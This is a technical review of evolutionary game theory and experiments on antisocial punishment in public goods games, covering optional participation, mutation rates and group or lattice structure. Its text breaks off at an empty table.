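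In this model, free-riders can evolve to punish cooperators even without loners, but defection remained more common than cooperation at every intensity of selection and with every set of payoffs examined. Rand and Nowak point out that the model therefore cannot explain laboratory results, since people in compulsory games often cooperate and many punish free-riders.

They argue that people bring intuitions to the laboratory that they formed elsewhere, including in optional activities such as starting a business or sharing a flat. If so, some people who look like free-riders in a compulsory game may be loners who cannot opt out. This predicts that people who opt out when they can will contribute less when they have to play and will be more inclined to punish cooperators.

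### Two online experiments

Rand and Nowak tested the predictions in late 2010 with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Players in groups of four received 40 cents each, and the game doubled whatever they contributed. Before contributing, they could opt out and take 50 cents. This payment satisfies the model's condition on σ because it is more than the 40 cents they would keep if nobody contributed and less than the 80 cents they would earn if everyone contributed everything.

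In the first experiment, 73 people played this optional game and then a compulsory one with new partners, without learning the result of the first. The 32 per cent who opted out of the optional game contributed about 20 cents on average in the compulsory one, compared with about 31 cents for the others. Another 51 people played only the compulsory game and contributed about as much as the 73 did, so playing the optional game first doesn't seem to have changed behaviour.

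Dislike of risk might lead people both to opt out and to contribute little. When Rand and Nowak controlled for how willing participants said they were to take risks, the difference shrank from 11 cents to just under 9 and was barely significant (p = 0.047, or 0.053 with a different type of regression). But the second experiment, with 196 new participants, found a similar difference of about 7 cents.

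That experiment also added punishment to the compulsory game. Participants could do nothing, pay 4 cents to take 12 from another player, or pay 8 cents to take 24. They decided in advance what they would do to someone who gave 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 cents, so even participants who never met a full contributor stated how they would treat one.

The 25 per cent who had opted out were more willing to punish full contributors (p = 0.003). In the fitted regression, about 35 per cent of them would do so, compared with about 16 per cent of those who had chosen to play. The difference remained after Rand and Nowak controlled for how much the punisher had contributed, so the lower contributions of people who opt out do not fully explain it.

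This supports the prediction, with two qualifications. People who had opted out punished more than other participants did when the target had given 30 or 40 cents, but about equally when the target had given little. First, as Rand and Nowak note, they punished both low and high contributors. This is closer to L-PPN, which punishes both cooperators and defectors, than to the more successful L-PNN. Second, their behavior could reflect the general readiness to punish anyone that Philippsen and colleagues distinguished from antisocial punishment.

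The other qualification is that loners were not responsible for most of the antisocial punishment, even in the experiment that best supports the theory. People who opted out were more punitive than those who chose to play, but there were only a third as many of them. Based on the same fitted regression, they accounted for roughly 44 per cent of the planned spending on punishing full contributors, whereas loners account for four fifths of antisocial punishment in the model.

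### Experiments in Italian towns

Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023), in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, repeated the test in person with 236 people in northern and central Italy. They set up a mobile laboratory in places such as council chambers and recruited from the general population, though students, women and young people were over-represented. Participants earned about 20 euros on average, including a fee for turning up, compared with about a dollar in the online experiments.

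In the main experiment, 176 people played an optional and then a compulsory game without punishment, followed by an optional and then a compulsory game with it. The other 60 skipped the first game. Each player had 40 tokens per game and could spend 4 or 8 of them to take 12 or 24 from another player, as in the online experiment. Pancotto and colleagues made an important addition by letting people who opted out of the third game punish those who had stayed in, and be punished themselves. Loners in the 24-strategy model are in this position, but no one was in the online experiments.

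The opt-outs rarely punished full contributors. They were less likely to do so than participants in the game, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. García and Traulsen exclude loners from punishment because they lack information, but that can't explain the opt-outs' restraint, since they had seen what the others contributed. Pancotto and colleagues conclude that these people simply wanted to avoid interaction.

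When the same people had to play, they were again no more likely than others to punish full contributors. The odds of punishing full contributors were about four times as high for low contributors as for other participants. Low contributors also punished full contributors more in the optional game, where people who disliked the game could leave.

The Italian results support only half of the rule that loners neither punish nor are punished. Loners seldom punished, but others did punish them, and high contributors fined them about as heavily as they fined free-riders. In the model, punishing loners harms cooperation because defectors use it to keep loners out. The punishment in the experiment need not have that effect, since players who contributed nothing punished less on average than the loners did.

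Despite the paper's title, contributions were highest when participation was compulsory and punishment was possible. They averaged 27.6 tokens, compared with 26.4 among participants in the optional game with punishment.

### Comparing the two sets of experiments

| | Rand and Nowak | Pancotto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 and 196, online | 176 and 60, in person |
| Payment for opting out | 50 cents (endowment of 40) | 40 tokens (endowment of 40) |
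| Opted out | 32% and 25% | 7% without punishment, 16% with it |
| Average compulsory contribution without punishment, out of 40 | Opt-outs 20, others 31 | Opt-outs 21, others 26 |
| Odds of opt-outs punishing a full contributor in the compulsory game, divided by the odds for others | About 3 | About 0.8 |

The payment for opting out is probably the most important difference. In Italy, it was no more than a free-rider would keep if nobody contributed, so free-riding could never pay less than opting out unless other players imposed fines. People who opted out could still be fined. Only 12 people opted out of the game without punishment, and 38 opted out of the game with it. They presumably disliked or distrusted the interaction, while the online payment could also attract people who expected others to contribute little. In the model, loners do well among defectors because opting out pays more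 than playing with them, which was true online but not in Italy.

The small number of opt-outs also makes the Italian estimate uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3. That range counts against an effect as large as the one online, but opting out could still double the odds of punishing a full contributor.

The statistical comparisons also differ. Pancotto and colleagues controlled for participants' trust in other people. If distrust leads people both to opt out and to punish, this control would remove part of the association that Rand and Nowak measured. They also examined opting out and low contributions in separate regressions. Someone who opted out and then gave nothing in the compulsory game counts in both categories, so the results don't show whether opting out matters among people who contribute equally little.

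In both sets of experiments, people who opted out contributed less than others when they had to play. In Italy, the difference was clearer in the game with punishment (24 tokens compared with 28, p = 0.02) than in the game without it (p = 0.09). But people who opted out still gave about half of their endowment or more, so they are not defectors in the model's sense. In both sets, people who contributed little were also more willing to punish full contributors, as in the sixteen cities.

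So far, the best-supported answer is that the punishers of cooperators are mainly people who take part and contribute little. The Italian data contradict the claim that loners do most of the antisocial punishment. The online data support only a weaker claim, that people who opt out for a better payment are individually more likely to punish full contributors. That claim rests on about 49 opt-outs in a single experiment, which needs to be repeated with an opt-out payment above the endowment.

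This answer is a problem for both sides of the theoretical dispute. It supports García and Traulsen's decision not to let loners punish, but their nine-strategy model contains almost no antisocial punishment when mutations are rare. Rand and Nowak's full strategy set does produce antisocial punishment, but mostly by loners rather than free-riders. The compulsory game produces many antisocial defectors but hardly any cooperators for them to punish.

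## How does frequent mutation keep punishers of cooperators in the population?

When mutation is rare, a population seldom contains more than two strategies, so free-riders who would punish contributors rarely meet any. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, a single group of four can contain a full contributor, a free-rider and someone who fines them both. Models with frequent mutation come closer to this mix because mutation keeps bringing back strategies that selection removes.

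### The balance between mutation and selection

Suppose there are M strategies, and a player who changes strategy picks one at random with probability u. In each update, mutation then adds a player to any given strategy with probability u/M. Imitation adds one with probability (1 − u)φx, where x is the strategy's share of the population and φ is how often others copy its players, relative to the average player. The strategy loses a player with probability x. Gains and losses balance when

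$$x = \frac{u/M}{1 - (1-u)\,\varphi}.$$

The lone antisocial defector in a population of cooperators had about half the average chance of being imitated, so φ is about 0.5. With eight strategies and cooperators still in the majority, antisocial defectors would settle at about 0.25 per cent of the population when the mutation rate u is 0.01, and 2.3 per cent when it is 0.1. Mutation alone keeps even a strategy that nobody copies at a share of u/M.

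Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, derive an exact relation that holds for common strategies too, and for selection of any strength. The average share of strategy k is

$$\bar{x}_k = \frac{1}{M} + \frac{N(1-u)}{u}\,\bar{s}_k,$$

where s̄_k is the average change in its share that selection causes in one update. Mutation explains why a losing strategy is present at all. Whether its share lies above or below 1/M depends only on whether selection, averaged over time, adds to it or takes away from it.

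The mutation rate can also change which strategy selection favours. Antal and colleagues give an example of a two-player game under weak selection. Two cooperators earn 10 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 11 and the cooperator earns 1. If either player is a loner, both earn nothing. When mutation is rare, cooperators are the most common type because they gain much more than defectors do by replacing loners. When mutation is frequent, all three types coexist, and a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator against every partner except a loner. Defectors become the most common type once the population size times the mutation rate (Nu) exceeds 2, which in a population of 100 means a mutation rate above 0.02.

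In this theory, mutation is rare when the mutation rate u is well below 1/N, where N is the population size, and frequent when u is well above 1/N. For 100 players, the threshold is 0.01, or about one mutant per 100 updates.

### Mutation as a supply of pro-social punishers

Before anyone studied antisocial punishment in this setting, frequent mutation seemed to favor cooperation. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) studied the restricted strategy sets with the standard parameters (N = 100, n = 5, r = 3, c = β = σ = 1 and γ = 0.3). In their model, a player imitates another player chosen at random whenever the other earns more.

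In the compulsory game without punishment, defectors were the majority at every mutation rate. When pro-social punishers were among the available strategies, defectors prevailed only if mutation was rare. At high mutation rates, cooperators who punish nobody were the largest group.

A defector saves 0.424 by not contributing, the same lead over cooperators as in the rare-mutation calculation. Each pro-social punisher has a 4/99 chance of meeting a given defector and, when they meet, reduces its payoff by 1, which lowers the defector's average payoff by 0.04. It therefore takes 10.5 punishers to cancel the saving. Mutation alone keeps each of the three strategies at an average share of at least u/3, so once u exceeds 0.315 it supplies those 10.5 punishers even if nobody copies them.

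This fits what Traulsen and colleagues found. With u around 0.2, the population could settle near either full defection or full cooperation, and could switch between them by chance. With u = 0.5, only the cooperative outcome remained. Under their imitation rule, a large population at that rate settles at about 58 per cent ordinary cooperators, 24 per cent punishers and 18 per cent defectors.

Ordinary cooperators are second-order free-riders: they contribute but leave the punishing to others. They do best because mutation keeps supplying punishers whom they don't have to support. These punishers are barely more common than defectors. Loners matter little when mutation is frequent, since ordinary cooperators are the most common type whether or not players can opt out. When mutation is rare, loners are essential, and in the optional game pro-social punishers dominate the population 94 per cent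 of the time under this imitation rule.

*Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) describes a similar pattern in a separate model that also has only pro-social punishers. Defectors made up almost the whole population at low mutation rates, while cooperators made up as much as half of it at higher rates. As mutation became nearly certain, each of the three types approached a third of the population.

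Enough randomness moves any population towards equal shares of each strategy, which raises cooperation where it was rare without making it advantageous. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) examines this effect alone in games where a player's gain from defecting doesn't depend on what others do. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, a player in these games cooperates most of the time only when payoffs favour cooperation, however high the mutation rate. In the model of Traulsen and colleagues, mutation also changes what other players earn, because it supplies punishers. Ordinary cooperators reach 58 per cent when u = 0.5, compared with the third that randomness alone would give them.

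Too much mutation can reduce cooperation. *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game* (2021) simulates players who also have reputations. Cooperation was highest with one to four mutants in every ten time periods and fell suddenly at higher mutation rates, where uncooperative strategies arrived faster than selection could remove them.

### Supplying both kinds of punisher

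Hauser and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full strategy sets. Mutation then produced punishers of cooperators as readily as punishers of defectors, and the benefit to cooperation disappeared.

The result is easiest to derive for the compulsory game when u is close to 1 and all strategies are almost equally common. Hauser and colleagues call this limit physically unrealistic but use it because they can solve it exactly. Let D = (n − 1)/(N − 1) be the chance that any particular other player is in the same group, and let Fc be the effective cost of contributing, which is the defector's lead d from the rare-mutation calculation. If X_PC players punish cooperators and X_PD players punish defectors, a cooperator and a defector who punish nobody earn

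$$\pi_{C} = B - Fc - \beta D X_{PC}, \qquad \pi_{D} = B - \beta D X_{PD},$$

where B is the return from the common pool. A player who punishes others also pays γD for each player of the type it punishes.

In the restricted set, a third of the population is C-NNN, a third C-NPN and a third D-NNN. Nobody punishes cooperators. C-NNN earns B − Fc, C-NPN earns γDN/3 less than that, and D-NNN earns B − βDN/3. The average payoff of the two cooperating strategies exceeds the population's average by

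$$\Delta_C = \frac{DN(2\beta-\gamma)}{18} - \frac{Fc}{3}.$$

With the standard parameters this is about 0.24, so selection favours cooperation. It would do so with any fine above 0.465.

In the full set, half of the eight strategies punish cooperators and half punish defectors. Cooperators and defectors lose the same amount in fines and spend the same amount on fining others. Both β and γ drop out, leaving

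$$\Delta_C = -\frac{Fc}{2} \approx -0.21,$$

which is exactly what cooperators would get if nobody could punish at all.

The cancellation is visible in the payoffs of individual strategies. Each cooperating strategy has a defecting counterpart that treats cooperators as the first treats defectors, and defectors as the first treats cooperators. The table gives the payoffs when all eight strategies are equally common. The population's average payoff is −1.60.

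| Cooperating strategy | Payoff | Its mirror image | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-NNN (punishes nobody) | −1.23 | D-NNN | −0.81 |
| C-NPN (punishes the other type) | −1.84 | D-PNN | −1.41 |
| C-PNN (punishes its own type) | −1.79 | D-NPN | −1.36 |
| C-PPN (punishes everyone) | −2.39 | D-PPN | −1.97 |

The defector's payoff is higher by 0.42, the effective cost of contributing, in every row. Stronger selection magnifies these differences but cannot reverse any of them, so it doesn't affect the direction of the result in this limit.

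D-PNN, the free-rider who punishes cooperators, earns more than the population average, so it should be slightly more common than one in eight. It does well because it doesn't contribute and doesn't fine its own kind. Punishing cooperators lowers its payoff by 0.61 compared with D-NNN. A strategy can therefore be more common than the neutral share even when its antisocial punishment is a pure loss.

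### How small differences in number count

For players who punish nobody, the two payoff equations above make cooperating the better choice only if

$$X_{PD} - X_{PC} > \frac{Fc}{\beta D} = 10.5.$$

In a population of 100, contributing earns more than defecting only if punishers of defectors outnumber punishers of cooperators by about 10.5. The total number of punishers is irrelevant. If 15 players punish defectors and nobody punishes cooperators, contributing earns more. If 5 players then start punishing cooperators, it no longer does, although three quarters of all punishers still punish defectors.

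Antisocial punishers can have a large effect even when they are rare, so a modeller who omits them because they earn so little may draw the wrong conclusions about the other strategies. Hauser and colleagues make the more general point that when players often choose at random, some will play even extremely poor strategies, which changes what other strategies earn.

The margin is also narrow in the other direction. With 60 punishers of defectors and 45 punishers of cooperators, contributing would be the better strategy despite so much antisocial punishment.

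### Simulations at lower mutation rates

To see how far the result extends, Hauser and colleagues simulated mutation rates from 0.01 to 1 for ten million generations each and averaged the results over the second half of each run. In the full compulsory set, defectors outnumbered cooperators throughout. Selection never favoured cooperation in the full optional set either. Punishment helped cooperation only in the restricted set.

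They then held the mutation rate at a fairly high value and varied the intensity of selection from 0.1 to 10, where 1 is the usual intensity. Cooperation again did well only when nobody could punish cooperators.

When selection is weak, the cancellation doesn't even need frequent mutation. Antal and colleagues show that weak selection favours strategy k if

$$L_k + Nu\,H_k > 0,$$

where H_k compares its payoff with the average when all strategies are equally common, and L_k measures how well it does when it competes with one other strategy at a time. In the full compulsory set, averaging over the four cooperating strategies removes β and γ from both terms, for the same reason that the mirror images differ only by the cost of contributing. Punishment then makes no difference to the overall level of cooperation at any mutation rate. (The optional game needs a more complicated version, because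 its payoffs depend on how many members of a group take part. *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies* (2011) supplies a method for such games.)

Hauser and colleagues also conclude that selection disfavours every kind of punishment in the compulsory game, because strategies that punish defectors never exceeded a neutral level of 50 per cent. This conclusion holds for the full set, in which half of the strategies punish defectors. It is too broad for the restricted set, in which only one strategy in three does so and a share below 50 per cent could still be above neutral. As u approaches 1, the pro-social punisher in the restricted set earns 0.04 more than the population average, so selection slightly favours it.

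### Why protecting loners stops working

Exempting loners from punishing and being punished restored cooperation when mutation was rare, but it undermines cooperation at high mutation rates. The table gives the cooperators' average payoff minus the population's average, calculated from the payoff equations of Hauser and colleagues and of Rand and Nowak, assuming the standard parameters and equally common strategies.

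| Strategies allowed | Compulsory game | Optional game |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Restricted set | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Full set | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Loners neither punish nor suffer punishment | – | −0.43 |

In the set of nine strategies, 44 of every 100 players punish any given participant's type. Each participant loses an average of about 2.3 to fines and the cost of fining others. Cooperators end with −1.48 and defectors with −1.13, while loners avoid these losses by not taking part and keep their income of 1.

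When mutation was rare, punishers seldom had anyone to punish. When it is frequent, every kind of punisher is present and punishment is continual. Hauser and colleagues found that cooperation was at a disadvantage under this rule when mutation was frequent enough, but they left open how that threshold depends on the game's parameters. Weaker selection made loners less common in these simulations, though defectors still outnumbered cooperators.

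### Present is not the same as successful

In the optional game, more mutation led to less antisocial punishment over the range that Rand and Nowak simulated. They ran 1,000 random sets of parameters for 100 million generations each at u = 0.001 and again at u = 0.01, and compared the averages with the rare-mutation calculation.

| Share of the population | u → 0 | u = 0.001 | u = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
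| All cooperators | 33.6% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| All strategies that punish cooperators | 39.6% | 37.0% | 25.3% |
| All strategies that punish defectors | 41.3% | 38.0% | 25.3% |
| L-PNN (loner, punishes cooperators) | 21.8% | 24.1% | 20.7% |
| L-PPN (loner, punishes cooperators and defectors) | 9.6% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| D-PNP (defector, punishes cooperators and loners) | 7.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| D-PNN (defector, punishes cooperators) | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
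| L-NNN (loner, punishes nobody) | 3.6% | 4.3% | 14.1% |

Cooperation is hardly less or more common at u = 0.01 than in the rare-mutation limit, but antisocial punishment is down by more than a third. Nearly all of that drop comes from L-PPN and D-PNP, the two strategies that punish a second type as well as cooperators. L-PNN, the loner strategy that punishes only cooperators, the type that can replace it, remains almost as common.

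Punishers lose more payoff when mutation is frequent because targets keep appearing. In a population of loners with u = 0.01, mutation alone maintains an average of a third of a cooperator among 100 players. Imposing a fine lowers the punisher's payoff by an average of 2.5 in the random parameter sets, so each cooperator in the population lowers the average payoff of every loner who punishes cooperators by 0.1, and the expected loss is about 0.03. This is too large for drift to dominate, which happens only when differences in payoff are well below 1/N, or 0.01 here. Non-punishing loners should therefore take over from L-PNN roughly three times as often as under neutral drift. At u = 0.001 the expected loss is ten times smaller and has little effect, which is why the middle column closely resembles the first.

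L-PPN pays twice, once for the stray cooperators and once for the stray defectors, although the defectors were never a threat to it.

How these figures compare with chance depends on the benchmark. All three totals for antisocial punishment are below the neutral 50 per cent. Against the 33 per cent benchmark, which leaves out strategies that punish their own type, antisocial punishment is more common than chance at u → 0 and u = 0.001, but less common at u = 0.01.

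The totals combine strategies that fare very differently. At u = 0.01, L-PNN is still about five times as common as the 4.2 per cent expected without selection, so selection favours it strongly. D-PNN has become more common as mutation increased but remains far below that level. The strategies that punish their own type each make up about 0.1 per cent of the population, close to the minimum of u/24, or 0.04 per cent, that mutation guarantees. These strategies would disappear without mutation, but L-PNN would not.

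As the mutation rate u approaches 1, all strategies become equally common, so the share that punishes cooperators must rise to 50 per cent from 25 per cent at u = 0.01. Antisocial punishment is common at both extremes of the mutation rate and less common in between. It barely lowers punishers' payoffs when mutation is very rare, and it protects the populations that adopt it. It lowers their payoffs substantially when mutation is very frequent, but selection then has too little influence to remove it. A high or rising frequency of antisocial punishment is therefore not evidence that it benefits punishers.

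### What if some experiments are more likely than others?

The cancellation depends on the assumption that a mutant in these models is as likely to start punishing cooperators as to start punishing defectors. This amounts to assuming that people try antisocial punishment as readily as they try punishing free-riders, while leaving antisocial punishers out of the model amounts to assuming that nobody ever tries it. Neither assumption about how people experiment follows from the rules of the game.

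García and Traulsen showed that unequal mutation paths matter when mutation is rare, and they saw no reason why the paths should not matter at higher rates too. In their simulations of a different game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the paths still mattered at the higher of the two mutation rates they tried.

The cancellation would still hold under some departures from equal mutation chances. When mutation changes one letter of the strategy code at a time, a player is as likely to start punishing cooperators as to start punishing defectors. Without selection, all 24 strategies would still be equally common.

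A bias in the first letter also makes little difference. Suppose players who experiment are more likely to try cooperating than defecting, but choose whom to punish independently of that. There are then more cooperators to punish, so anyone who punishes them loses more payoff, whether that punisher cooperates or defects. The comparison between the two types still depends on X_PD − X_PC.

A bias in whom mutants choose to punish would upset this balance. Antal and colleagues offer a way to calculate the effect, which is to count a strategy twice if mutants choose it twice as often. Suppose mutants in the compulsory game choose each of the four antisocial strategies half as often as each of the other four. There are then effectively 12 strategies, of which 6 punish defectors and 4 punish cooperators. When mutation is very frequent, about 50 players in 100 punish defectors and 33 punish cooperators.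 This gap of 17 exceeds the 10.5 needed for cooperators to earn more than defectors, and they earn about 0.25 more.

With the standard parameters, frequent mutation favours cooperation only if people try antisocial strategies less than about 65 per cent as often as the others. The finding of Hauser and colleagues is therefore exact when mutation picks every strategy equally often, but not very robust to bias in that choice.

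### Do people experiment evenly?

Traulsen and colleagues justify mutation rates above 10 per cent by noting that about 20 per cent of players cooperate in compulsory games without punishment, where defecting always pays more. If all those cooperators were experimenting at random, the mutation rate u would have to be about 0.35 under their imitation rule. That figure is better treated as an upper limit, since many people contribute because they want to or because they expect others to.

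More direct evidence comes from a 400-player experiment in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Groups of 16 played 25 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in each round every player chose one move to use against all four neighbours. A player's chance of switching to the other move rose with the payoff of the most successful neighbour using it, as the models assume.

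The analysis counts a switch as mutation if all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, but some of these switches were probably not random, since a cooperator surrounded by cooperators has an obvious reason to try defecting. Choices also depended on a player's own last move. Players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate in that situation. A model in which players who explore pick a strategy at random does not capture these patterns. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) also treats human exploration as biased, citing an experiment in which payoffs affected its direction.

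These studies concern the choice between cooperating and defecting, the part of the strategy in which a bias matters least. The players could not punish anyone, so the results do not show whether people try out punishing cooperators as readily as punishing defectors.

The public goods experiments provide indirect evidence. Across the sixteen cities, people fined those who had given nothing about eight times as often as those who had given everything. They fined both equally often, as the cancellation requires, only in Muscat and Riyadh. The margin of 10.5 in 100 comes from the models' standard example and does not apply to a game with other stakes. Still, if these fining rates reflect how people try out strategies, mutation would support cooperation in most of the cities but not in those two.

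Fines in an experiment don't measure mutation alone, though, because people also fine out of anger, habit and deliberate choice. A person who has settled on punishing free-riders, for example, is no longer exploring. The distracted students in Nanjing provide better evidence of what carelessness does, but even they fined people who contributed as much as they did or more only about half as often as people who contributed less.

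The exploration rate also changes over time, and it fell during the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* notes that most models assume a fixed rate that is the same for everyone, and suggests that outside shocks may set off new bursts of exploration. A group of strangers may therefore start with every kind of punisher present and move towards conditions in which imitation decides who remains. Experimenters could test for the relevant bias by giving people a new game, letting them punish from the first round, and recording whom they fine before they have seen what punishment does. The closest existing data are from the first round in the sixteen cities, where most participant pools clearly preferred to fine lower contributors.

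## Do groups and networks protect cooperators from punishment?

In most of the models described so far, any player is equally likely to meet any other, so cooperators are grouped with their punishers at random. People, however, interact mainly with the same neighbours, colleagues and relatives. Theorists expected such local interaction to help cooperators, even where defectors could punish them.

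### Why local interaction should help

On a network, players copy their neighbours, so cooperators tend to cluster and receive most of one another's contributions. Modellers call this network reciprocity. In a population divided into groups, the groups with more cooperators grow faster and send out more members. Either effect could also spread pro-social punishment, since punishers who live together seldom have to give up payoff to fine others and gain from keeping defectors out.

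Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, note that earlier theorists, including Rand and Nowak, had expected group structure to favour pro-social punishment even when defectors could punish too, but nobody had yet modelled this.

Network structure does not always help cooperators, even when only defectors can be fined. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) reports that defectors always died out with a fine of 5 on a network where each player has four neighbours and r = 3. With a fine of 0.7, fewer starting populations led to cooperation on this network than in a mixed population.

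### When payoffs decide who survives

Rand, Armao, Nakamaru and Ohtsuki (2010) modelled antisocial punishment on a lattice, a grid where players interact only with their neighbours. According to Hauser and colleagues' summary, antisocial punishment prevented cooperative mutants from invading populations of defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

This result is for viability updating, in which payoffs affect only survival. In *The coevolution of altruism and punishment*, Nakamaru contrasts this with a fertility model, in which payoffs affect only reproduction. The difference matters because harming a neighbour under viability updating makes the neighbour's place more likely to become free, and the player's own strategy may then fill it.

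Armao (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics, Cooperation, and Costly Punishment*, works out the effect for the same research project's eight-strategy game, though in a mixed population instead of on a lattice. A player interacts with a small random group, and the lower its payoff, the more likely it is to give up its strategy and copy a random member of that group. If selection is weak, strategy i does as well against strategy j as if its payoff were

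$$z\,a_{ij} - a_{ji},$$

where z is the size of the group and a_ij is what i earns against j. The second term rewards i for lowering j's payoff. A fine therefore changes i's effective payoff by β − zγ, which is positive if the fine is more than z times its cost. With z = 4, a player gains by imposing any fine worth more than four times what it costs, whether the target is a cooperator or a defector.

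Armao's conditions also show why cooperators cannot invade. Let b be the benefit that a cooperator gives its partner at a cost of c. A single pro-social punisher (C-NPN) can spread among defectors who punish nobody if

$$\beta > b + z(c+\gamma).$$

With z = 4, c = γ = 1 and b = 3, the fine must exceed 11. Among defectors who punish cooperators (D-PNN), the condition becomes

$$-z(c+\gamma+\beta) > b-\gamma-\beta,$$

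and no fine can satisfy it. Stronger fines only make invasion harder, because the defectors outnumber the newcomer.

Nakamaru and Yoh Iwasa studied viability updating in 2006 with four strategies, none of which punished cooperators. In three parameter regions, C-NPN was the only strategy that no other could invade. Armao found that when all eight strategies were available, D-PPN replaced C-NPN as the only such strategy in all three regions. D-PPN is a defector who punishes everyone, including its own kind. It disappears under the replicator equation, a standard model in which strategies grow in proportion to their payoffs.

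Cooperation also fails under the replicator equation, but the population ends up as a different set of defectors, a mixture of D-NNN and D-PNN. If c = γ = 1 and β = 3, pro-social punishers must make up half of the population to beat D-NNN and 62.5 per cent to beat D-PNN. The choice between survival and reproduction therefore determines whether indiscriminate spite can last, but cooperation fails either way in Armao's mixed population.

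Nakamaru found that the update rule can matter with fewer strategies. Defectors who punished other defectors helped cooperators in the mixed viability model but not in the mixed fertility model. On a lattice, they helped pro-social punishers under both rules.

### Groups that grow and disperse

Powers and colleagues divided a population of 500 into groups, with four strategies: C-NNN, C-NPN, D-NNN and D-PNN. In this report's notation, the two kinds of punisher have the fitnesses

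$$w_{\text{C-NPN}} = 1 + rc\,x_C - c - \gamma x_D - \beta a,$$

$$w_{\text{D-PNN}} = 1 + rc\,x_C - \gamma x_C - \beta p,$$

where x_C and x_D are the shares of cooperators and defectors in the group, a is the share of D-PNN and p is the share of C-NPN. The parameters were c = 0.1, r = 9, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.5.

One cycle of the simulation runs as follows.

1. Players form groups of n at random.
2. Each group reproduces for T generations without any limit on its size, so groups with more cooperators usually grow larger.
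3. All the groups dissolve into a common pool, which shrinks back to 500 with the proportions of the strategies unchanged.
4. Each player mutates with a probability of 1 per cent, and the next cycle begins.

The four strategies started equally common. When the whole population formed a single group, cooperators survived only through mutation. D-PNN settled at about 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected if it had been neutral with D-NNN, because it kept losing payoff by punishing the few cooperators that mutation produced.

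The next table shows how small the groups had to be for cooperation to evolve when they dispersed after every generation (T = 1).

| Who could punish | Group size needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Below 9 |
| Only cooperators | Below 14 |
| Only defectors | Below 7 |
| Both | Below 9 |

The two kinds of punishment cancelled each other out, as they do under frequent mutation in a mixed population, but here the cause was the equal starting shares. Powers and colleagues found the same result when a fine reduced the punisher's payoff as much as the target's.

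The threshold of 9 equals r. In a smaller group r/n exceeds 1, so a contributor gets back more than it puts in. Defectors still get higher payoffs than the cooperators in their own group, but cooperators gain enough from one another to do better overall. Group structure therefore protected cooperators from antisocial punishment only where contributing was already in their own interest.

Small groups also prevented the collapse that occurs in a mixed population when C-NPN drifts to C-NNN. The two kinds of cooperator coexisted despite mutation, because groups with more defectors grew more slowly and contributed fewer members to the pool.

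### Groups that stay together for longer

Without antisocial punishment, cooperation could survive in larger groups if they stayed together for more generations. This is surprising, because in older models without punishment a long stay gives defectors time to take over every group they enter. Pro-social punishers can drive defectors out of a group instead, if they are common enough when it forms. They need a share above

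$$\frac{c+\gamma}{\beta+\gamma} = \frac{1}{3}$$

if everyone else is D-NNN. Groups above this threshold then grow faster than the rest for as long as they last.

If everyone else is D-PNN, the threshold rises to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{2(\beta+\gamma)} = \frac{7}{12}.$$

Powers and colleagues give 5/12 for this case, but that is the share of antisocial defectors at the threshold. Pro-social punishers need at least half of the group to win, because both sides fine equally hard and only the cooperators pay to contribute. For groups containing all four strategies, however, Powers and colleagues report a threshold of 5/12 in simulations.

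Even the smaller increase has a large effect. Pro-social punishers initially make up a quarter of the pool. They will make up more than a third of the members in about one in six random groups of 12, but more than 5/12 in only about one in twenty. Larger groups resemble the pool more closely, so fewer of them exceed either threshold. Adding antisocial punishers therefore greatly reduced the range of group sizes in which cooperation evolved, and keeping groups together extended that range less. The reduction was greater with stronger fines and disappeared when β was below 0.4.

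Powers and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishment undermines pro-social punishment as an explanation for cooperation in large groups of unrelated people. They assume that all members of a group interact equally with one another, but acknowledge that a large human group may have internal structure. The next model includes such structure.

### A layer of free-riders

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, used the same four strategies on a square lattice. Each player has four neighbours and belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. A player's payoff is the total from all five groups. A randomly chosen neighbour y then copies player x with probability

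$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(\pi_y-\pi_x)/0.5}}.$$

A player who earns 1 more than a neighbour has an 88 per cent chance of being copied by that neighbour. The fine β is the total a player loses when all four other members of a group punish them, so each punisher takes β/4 from the player's payoff and gives up γ/4 of their own. The model has no mutation.

Szolnoki and Perc studied two values of r. At r = 3.8, where cooperators can survive on the lattice even without punishment, antisocial punishers had hardly any effect. With a punishment cost of γ = 0.4, pro-social punishers replaced ordinary cooperators once β reached 0.229 and eliminated all defectors once it reached 0.361. D-PNN survived only in a small region where the punishment cost was very low.

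At r = 3.0, cooperators die out without punishment. They also die out if the only strategies are C-NPN and D-PNN, whatever the fine or its cost. But when non-punishing defectors are also present, C-NPN can take over the population.

The payoffs where cooperators and defectors meet help explain this. The table below compares a cooperator with a neighbouring defector at r = 3, with a fine of β = 0.8 and a cost of γ = 0.36. Szolnoki and Perc simulated this case, and the payoffs follow from their equations. Each pair lists the cooperator's payoff first.

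| Where they meet | No punishment | C-NPN and D-NNN | C-NPN and D-PNN |
|---|---|---|---|
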